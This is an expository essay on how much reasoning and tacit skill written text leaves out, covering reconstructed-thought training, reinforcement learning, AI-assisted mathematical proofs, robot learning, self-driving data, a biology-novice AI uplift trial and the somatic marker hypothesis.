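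The model that wrote the analyses had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which acquired much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The analyses therefore brought in reasoning from outside the documents, so the comparison with Llama overstates how much reasoning could be extracted from human text. On some tests, though, models trained on the analyses outperformed the model that had written them.

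The analyses were longest for mathematics and physics, and shorter for expert texts than for undergraduate ones. If the analyses mainly restored what writers had left out, we would expect those of expert texts to be longer, given how much experts skip. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert texts contain more specialised concepts but don't need more steps of reasoning. Alternatively, the model may have been unable to tell what the experts had omitted.

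### Right thoughts and useful thoughts

None of these studies compared a reconstructed thought with what the author had been thinking. Ruan and colleagues call theirs a "proxy" for human thoughts. A direct comparison would be possible on a small scale. Mathematicians could think aloud while looking for a proof, as Durkin's subjects did with their puzzles, and a model could then try to reconstruct the recording from the finished text.

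A model would probably do badly at recovering the steps an author left out. When it writes a thought for a chunk of text it has already seen, it knows where the reasoning has to end up. It can construct a plausible route to that conclusion, much as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 study came up with reasons for choosing one of several identical pairs of stockings. If the author spent a week on an approach that failed, and nothing in the final text depends on it, the model can't recover that work.

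Whether the reconstructed reasoning matches the author's seems to matter little for test performance. A model still got most of the benefit on MATH when the thoughts were attached to the wrong pages, and other models improved by reading an imaginary reader's analyses. As with 17 × 24 = 408, a process that differs from the author's is good enough if it also works on the next problem. Inaccurate reconstructions would do more harm if they left out something the author learned during the lost week, such as how long to persist with an idea.

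### New proofs from finished ones

Published proofs are an extreme case of text that omits the search behind it. If models could not learn to find proofs from such text, they should be poor at mathematical research. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own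 checker and tested everything the main theorems depend on with a separately written one, and neither found an error.

Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many operations it takes to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n³ operations, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the result, an exponent of exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, so a system that only reproduced what mathematicians believed would have leaned toward the wrong answer.

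Models trained on finished proofs still learned to find new ones. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is harder to judge how much of the proof Claude found. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered the work toward the right analogue of that setting. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

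Their argument developed from one that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats. For example, the root 1 of (x − 1)² has multiplicity two, which one can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the new proof instead used a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

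Other results needed less guidance. Williams counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released together in October 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that puts the number at 377, most of them from a single prompt. On either count, these results are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what models can do alone, though the individual problems were less famous.

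Human text supplied much of the material. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In August, Claude had already raised a bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic credited decades of earlier research for this and did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. The models learned to search even though the published literature mostly lacked a record of how mathematicians had searched.

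### Every step written out

A project on Fermat's Last Theorem tested more directly whether models can recover omitted steps. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published the first proof in 1995. The proof assistant Lean checks every step, so anyone who translates a published proof into it has to supply the steps left to readers, including those in the papers that the proof cites. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents completed a translation after running largely on their own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

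These steps are valid, which none of the training studies can guarantee for its reconstructed thoughts. They may differ from the steps the original authors had in mind, but that doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true.

A complete list of steps can still omit much of what a mathematician would call the reasoning, such as which idea makes the proof succeed and what made anyone think of trying it. This matters to someone who wants to know why a theorem is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis omits no steps, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several models. It reduces the main inequality, and with it the hypothesis, to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

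### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining alone doesn't explain these results. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and a model can learn to search this way without reading about anyone's failed attempts.

Some habits of search appear before that stage. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) put deliberate errors into chains of reasoning and tested whether models still reached the right answer. The ability to recover from an error appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily as the models trained on more text. Text evidently contains enough examples of people noticing mistakes, or enough correct reasoning to expose a mistake, for a model to learn some of this ability by imitation.

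Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or selects ones it already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning had a higher success rate on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems.

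Given many attempts, a base model can solve more problems than the same model after reinforcement learning, because small chances of success add up. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, that probability reaches 99% over 256 attempts. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 60% however often it tries. On this view, the base model had learned the solutions from text, and reinforcement learning made it produce them reliably but with less variety.

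The comparison is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited, because a model that gives every word some small probability will eventually write out any proof, whether or not it knows how to prove the theorem. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) also found in *ProRL* that longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks enabled a model to solve problems on which the original had failed every time. So selection probably isn't the full explanation, especially for long arguments in which many individually unlikely choices all have to be right.

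Even if reinforcement learning adds a lot, it depends on what the model has already learned, because a model gets no reward until it succeeds at something. A model that solves one problem in 80 will soon have some successes to learn from, but at a rate of one in a trillion it will almost certainly never have any.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues showed in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) that a model's existing reasoning habits can matter as much as whether it reaches correct answers. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on a number game using the same reinforcement learning. Qwen, which already tended to check its work and back out of dead ends, improved much more. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits, even if the examples reached wrong answers. It also caught up after further pretraining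 on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of the habits. Ordinary text therefore records some of the search behind a solution, but perhaps too rarely for every model to learn it.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, measured how the two sources combine. They started with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which solved about one GSM8K problem in 80, and had a larger model insert thoughts into web pages and mathematical texts. With reinforcement learning alone, Llama averaged 12% on five reasoning tests. Training it first on the raw text raised the average to 16%, and training it first on the text with inserted thoughts instead raised it to 35%.

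They also tried reinforcement learning on the text. The model read the beginning of a passage, wrote a thought and predicted what came next, and a larger model judged whether the prediction matched the actual continuation. This raised the final average to 38%. The model was rewarded for matching what a person wrote, so the method is as much a way of learning from text as an alternative to it.

The same treatment did not help Qwen3 8B, a newer model that could already reason well. When Tan and colleagues trained it on text with thoughts, its scores fell on all five tests, from an average of 59% to 43%. Training on raw text also lowered its scores. Reinforcement learning on the text then brought the average back to its starting level. Reconstructed thoughts seem to be most useful to models that, like Llama 3, have had little equivalent training.

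None of these experiments measures how much text and reinforcement learning each contribute. The larger model that inserted the thoughts for Tan and colleagues had already been trained with reinforcement learning, as had the system that produced the analyses Wang and colleagues used. Text used to train one model can therefore include what another learned by trial and error. The best-supported conclusion is that human text gives models enough of the method to start succeeding, and that practice on problems with checkable answers can make up for much of what the text leaves out.

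### Where no program can check the answer

According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on "anything you can definitely test". Many decisions at work can't be tested, at least not quickly. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Ishibashi and colleagues wanted to extract reasoning from legal texts because no program can mark a judge's decision right or wrong.

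A program can test whether software runs and gives the right output, but not whether it suits the plans of the people who will maintain it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI was writing most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Finished code records what programmers decided but seldom why, or which alternatives they rejected, so a natural explanation is that models lack the judgement behind those decisions. The figure doesn't show how often this is the reason, because steering can mean either rescuing a model from a bad design or telling it which feature to build.

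In the first half of 2025, the evaluation group METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though the models they used are now old. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so, like the shoppers, they were wrong about what had affected them.

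One likely reason for the slowdown is that the models didn't use the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. Long-standing contributors know which parts of the code break easily and what the other maintainers will object to. A skilled programmer who had just joined would lack this knowledge too, so the result doesn't show that models are worse than people at learning it. Developers could write much of it down, and a model could ask them for the rest, as the interviewers asked the surgeons.

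METR repeated the experiment with later models and published preliminary results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so these figures probably understate the benefit. A change of this size in about a year suggests that missing project knowledge was an obstacle that better models could partly overcome, perhaps by reading more of the code before changing it.

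In research, the hardest judgement for models to recover may be which problem or approach is worth pursuing. Alpöge supplied some of that judgement for the Riemann proof by choosing which two ideas to combine, and he had a career in number theory to draw on. The October results that came from single prompts needed no such help once someone had picked the problem. But OpenAI could take well-posed questions from the mathematical literature, where people had spent decades deciding what was worth asking.

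## Physical skill in robots and in people following instructions

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers whose programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled this as a shock in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By then, his university, Carnegie Mellon, had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could still offer only "a complex and unreliable machine" for moving the pieces.

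Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of their brains have become efficiently organised for both. The kind of reasoning chess requires may be less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, although this was hard to see when they had no competitors. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

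If he was right, the skills that took longest to evolve would be the ones people find easiest and can say least about. That would be a problem for a system that learns from text.

### Does it still hold?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it. Researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers attempt tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Ignoring such tasks makes human and machine difficulty seem to be opposites. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

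Narayanan's objection works against the paradox as a general law, but robots' trouble with physical skills doesn't depend on how one samples tasks. He also points out that recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until machines suddenly became good at it around 2012. A skill may be hard for machines only until someone finds the right data and enough computing power.

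The contrast that surprised Moravec is still visible in late 2026, even in chess. A computer that can choose a move would no longer impress anyone, but robots can still struggle to move the pieces. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, a November 2026 study of robots moving chess pieces, the models in one comparison scored between 55% and 78% after 10,000 demonstrations. These were small research models, and the best robots do much better on simple tasks.

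### From pictures to motor commands

Developers build most current robot models by taking a network already trained on text and images and training it further on recorded movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. One of the best documented is Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Its larger part, with 4 billion parameters, started as Google's Gemma 3, a model of text and images. An attached network of 860 million parameters produces the movements.

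The model takes in pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The smaller network starts with random numbers and corrects them over five rounds to form a plan of 50 small steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so the plan covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then follows a new plan based on newer pictures. A simple controller converts each step into commands for the motors.

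The training data come mainly from people who operated robots by remote control. The training objective is to maximise

log p(next movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

which is the same objective as in pretraining, with about a second of movement in place of the next word. The robot model is again imitating people, but this time from a record of what they did.

A model trained only to imitate people folding shirts tends toward an average of their good and bad, quick and slow attempts. Ai and colleagues had people score each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, then included these labels in the instruction during training. When the robot is working, the instruction always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Adding worse recordings could make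 a model worse without labels, but the models trained with labels kept improving. Failed attempts, which writers usually leave out, can therefore be useful for training a robot if someone marks them as failures.

Some of what the robot needed to know was hard to put into words. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and Ai and colleagues found it hard to describe what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like. They used a second model to draw a picture of how the scene should look when the step is finished, and gave the robot model that picture along with the instruction.

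### What text and images contribute

Researchers can measure how much earlier training contributes to a robot model's performance by varying the starting network and keeping everything else the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLM4VLA*, using simulated robots in three test environments, and found that networks pretrained on text and images consistently did better than networks trained from scratch. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports that a network starting from random parameters did much worse than a pretrained one on every benchmark tested.

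The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a better model of text and images makes a better robot. In *StarVLA-α*, stronger starting models generally led to better results. Zhang and colleagues compared more models and found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of the robot's performance. In some environments Kosmos-2, which specialises in locating the things a text mentions in an image, did better than Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5-VL. Training the starting model to answer questions about scenes or estimate depth did not reliably help either.

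Zhang and colleagues also froze parts of the network so that robot training could not change them. Freezing the part that processes images hurt performance badly, while freezing the language part hurt it less. Much of what pretraining contributes therefore seems to be object recognition, and even that needs adjusting before it can guide a hand. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that supports this, in which the robot did best in unfamiliar settings when it started from a model trained to connect words with places in an image.

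But robot training can also damage what the network had learned. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a light adjustment gave a better starting point than retraining every parameter, because heavy retraining degraded useful knowledge.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) gives an example of knowledge that a robot couldn't use. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, put an eggplant on a plate in four out of five attempts, but failed all five when the instruction asked for an ingredient of ratatouille instead. The model π0.5 started from very likely knew what goes into ratatouille. π0.5 also failed every time when asked for something to fix a mug (glue) or for the smallest object on the table. Pigey, the system the paper proposes, succeeded on all of these. Each task had only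 five attempts, but π0.5's 0 out of 40 across the two kinds of indirect instruction is hard to attribute to luck.

Some robot models barely use the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tested a model in scenes whose layout had always indicated the task during training, and then asked for a different task. It completed the new task on 0% of trials, though the same design succeeded on 97% in scenes where only the instruction indicated the task. π0.5 followed the changed instruction on 28% of trials. We should expect this from training that rewards only prediction. If the layout already determines the movements, the words don't improve the predictions, so the model doesn't learn to use them.

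Ai and colleagues tested for the same problem by asking π0.7 to reverse a habit and put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. It did this much better than its predecessors. It also did better at indirect requests, such as picking up what one would use to eat soup, and better still with the generated pictures. So at least part of the earlier models' failure came from how developers trained them.

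### Peanut butter and keys

Learning what a knife is for doesn't teach a robot how hard to press. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including spreading peanut butter, turning a key and washing a greasy pan. The company recorded under nine hours of data for most tasks and used the recordings to further train two models. One was based on π0.6, which had already learned from a large and varied collection of robot movements. It succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task on average. The other, a standard model of text and images, never succeeded and got 9% of the way through on average.

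The company says nobody posts instructions online for how to move one's arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it and nobody knows how to explain it. This fairly describes tacit knowledge, though the company also sells robot models and has reason to stress how much those models need robot data.

The chess study found no such advantage from earlier robot training. It trained π0.5 and a version that had skipped that training on the same number of demonstrations, 10,000, and both improved at the same rate and reached 60%. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of demonstrations. At a minute per attempt, nine hours would give about 540. With 10,000, a model can perhaps learn the basic movements without earlier robot training, and the study warns that such training may matter more when demonstrations are scarce. Moving a chess piece is also a single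 narrow task, and easier than using a key.

Both results suggest that text and pictures don't supply the movements, which have to come from recordings of some kind. Even the recordings leave things out. π0.7 receives pictures and joint positions but no touch readings, so it has to judge force from how things look and how the arm responds. It also has to learn timing from robot training. A plan may take up to 240 milliseconds to be ready, so developers simulate delays during training to keep the robot's movements smooth.

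### Unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that the model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. In one test, it had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its recordings of folding came from smaller, lighter arms. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots, tried this task for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The model also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas the people in its recordings had usually tilted the gripper.

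π0.7 could not do longer tasks from a single request. But when someone talked it through the steps of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"), it could do them. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a model to take over the person's role, and the robot did about as well. One of the researchers, Shi, said that an early attempt with the air fryer had a 5% success rate, and that spending half an hour improving the explanation raised it to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

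A robot can therefore learn a new task from words if it already has the movements that the words refer to. Polanyi similarly said that human pupils have to try things out before a teacher's instructions make sense. But it is hard to say how new the robot's tasks were. Ai and colleagues collected no robot recordings of them, but similar appliances appeared in other data, and the researchers admit that nobody can search so large a collection for everything related to the tasks.

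Other companies' models have improved quickly too. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the model as controlling a robot "from feet to fingertips", but Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged behind. The model's successor followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists dexterity first among the improvements.

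The start-up Generalist has gone furthest in collecting data. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that the company's GEN-1 model, trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings, raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. GEN-1.5, released in August, can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Generalist's researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it. Generalist believes such a short demonstration can't teach a robot how to grip or push, and only prompts the model to do something it can almost do already.

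### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure how much robot data is missing. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. A quick calculation gives a similar number for the text alone, since people read about 238 words a minute and would need 80,000 years to read ten trillion words without a break. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of, which paired video with the robot's movements, came to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

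Goldberg meant this figure partly as a provocation, since it assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the total amount of robot data grew tenfold every year, robots would catch up in five years. It has recently grown faster than that, at least on a generous definition of robot data.

| Collection | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | 100,000 |
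| All of YouTube (Goldberg) | 35,000 |
| First-person video used by Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 114 |
| Recordings used for GEN-1, April 2026 (Li Yuan) | 57 |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines (Goldberg) | 22 |
| Largest varied robot collection, August 2025 (Goldberg) | 1 |

The value of an hour of data also depends on what it records. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in four years by recording machines that sorted more than 100 million parcels. Those machines still can't fold a towel, because the data covers only parcel sorting. Ai and colleagues tested the value of variety by removing a fifth of their robot data. Removing the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks harmed performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

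It is also unclear why a robot should need as much data as a language model. GEN-1 trained on about thirty times as many hours of data as a four-year-old has been awake, by LeCun's count. A robot model doesn't have to learn everything from recordings of movement, because it starts with what it learned from text and images, much as a child starts with whatever evolution supplied.

Goldberg believes that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with other roboticists about how to get there. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate he moderated, in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for learning from data. Goldberg would first put robots to work using conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a path for the arm from geometry, and let them collect data while they work. His company does this, so he has both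 experience with the approach and a stake in it.

### Puppets, video and simulation

Most robot data come from remote operation. A person guides the robot through one task after another, perhaps folding the same towel many times, while the machine records the position of every joint. The recordings are precise but slow to make. Developers now need fewer of them for each new task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which outside companies upload recordings of their own task and Physical Intelligence adapts its latest model to it.

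Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data. A film of someone cooking shows what their hands did, but not the exact motion in three dimensions or how hard they pressed. In 2025 Goldberg did not expect computers to recover precise movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Developers have partly got round this by filming from the wearer's point of view and combining video with robot data. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, adding such video roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results on situations that only the human footage covered, but only for models already trained on enough varied robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, which it compares to 170 years of waking life.

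Simulation is inexpensive and works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects. A simulated glass can look perfect but behave wrongly, because whether a glass slips depends on tiny variations in the surfaces of the glass and the gripper, and on how each bends. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

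Recordings of skilled people doing a task also contain few of the mistakes from which a robot could learn to recover, just as a published proof omits the author's wrong turns. Physical Intelligence points out that any robot will make small mistakes, each of which puts it in a situation slightly unlike those in its training data. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and each goes wrong 1% of the time. A robot that can't recover will finish 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts, while one that recovers from nine mistakes out of ten will finish 90%. Robots can supply the missing examples themselves. When Ai and colleagues removed recordings of earlier models working on their own, including their mistakes, from π0.7's training data, the model did worse on every task they checked.

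### Driving without touching anything

Driving is a bodily skill that machines have learned mainly from sensor data. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026, and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, those miles amount to more than 1,200 years of driving, about ten times as long as Dyna Robotics' collection of first-person video.

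Self-driving cars had several advantages over robot hands. A car has little to control beyond steering, speed and braking, and it is meant to avoid touching anything, so it mostly avoids the contact physics that simulators get wrong. Waymo also combined learning with conventional engineering, and Goldberg notes that its cars could get guidance from remote human operators in unfamiliar situations. Even so, development took more than 15 years from the first tests on public roads.

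On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

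The cars' errors in this account seem to have been in interpreting the situation, which most people could have explained in a sentence. Nothing in the account suggests that the cars steered or braked badly, so the physical part of driving may no longer be the harder part to get right. Drivers rarely meet closed freeways and police roadblocks, so even 270 million miles may contain few examples, and written knowledge could help fill that gap.

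### 153 novices in a laboratory

People can already make the movements that robots can't, so they are a better test of how much know-how words can pass on. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five biology tasks. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid accurately to keeping cells alive and carrying out procedures lasting many days. The trial addressed the concern that chatbots might help untrained people acquire skills they could misuse.

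Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had first received four hours of training in using such models. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

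Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The secondary results were somewhat better for AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

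With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that these models did not have a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

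Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Some surgeons leave out steps when they teach, but their students can watch them work. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

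The difficulty of putting hand skills into words doesn't explain the models' failures very well. Experts had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because people traditionally learn it beside a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with no mentor and no AI, and it was also the task on which AI helped most. The models did worse on a task that required working out which materials to use. They often recommended the wrong ones, an error of knowledge that a correct written answer would have fixed.

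Collins found nobody who had built a laser from written sources alone. The novices, however, had video and unlimited attempts, and they were learning an established technique. They could discover by trial and error much of what their instructions left out.

Newer models might therefore do better, because more capable models make fewer wrong recommendations. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology models released since the trial already make fewer. People may also have become better at asking for help. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, so the model had only a beginner's description of what had gone wrong. A model with a camera feed could detect a mistake that the novice didn't know to mention. Using the same tools more may not be enough, though, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more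 likely to keep their cells alive.

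## Motivation and emotion

A novice whose cells keep dying has to decide whether to try again, change the method or work on something else. Laboratory manuals rarely cover this decision, and people who persist can seldom say what kept them going. Writers discuss their motives but can misreport them, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Writers also tend to leave out the passing feelings that steer attention and effort, such as boredom or a vague sense that something is wrong.

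A model trained on such text could learn a great deal about motives without acquiring anything that functions as they do in people. How much it would lack depends on what motives do. Neurologists have tried to find out by studying people whose brain damage dulled their feelings but left their intelligence largely intact.

### Two hours to choose a restaurant

The best-known case is EVR, a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant before damage to the lower, inner part of his frontal lobes. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intellect and memory remained above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But he divorced twice in two years, drifted from job to job and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

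Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the original description of EVR. When choosing a restaurant, EVR would discuss each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drive to each to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. Yet despite warnings from his family and friends, he invested all his savings in a partnership with a former coworker whom their company had fired, and he went bankrupt.

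EVR deliberated too long about where to have dinner and too little about his savings. Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). According to the hypothesis, when people consider an option, they have a trace of the bodily reaction that similar choices led to in the past. A bad reaction discourages them from choosing the option and a good one encourages them, even if they don't notice it. On this account, EVR could list the merits of every restaurant, but none felt like the right one, and he had no bad reaction to warn him when he met his business partner.

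One patient can't establish this. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* raises the objection that the injury in such cases may have damaged thinking as well as emotion.

### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce this kind of bad decision in the laboratory. In the Iowa gambling task, a player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this. The table shows the first ten cards of each deck.

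| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises an experiment, published in 1997, in which the group measured how much players' skin sweated before each choice and stopped the game every so often to ask what they knew about it. Healthy players typically had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th. But before they had any hunch, they had already begun to favour the good decks and to sweat more when they were about to choose a bad one. Patients with damage like EVR's did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, even when they had worked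 out which decks were bad, as several of them did.

If this is right, the healthy players had a skill they could not yet describe. A transcript of everything they said in the first half of the game would have left out whatever was guiding them.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they said. The Iowa group had only told players, "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," and asked how they felt about it. As with the surgeons, more specific questions might bring out more. Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the one deck they would choose if they had to stick to it.

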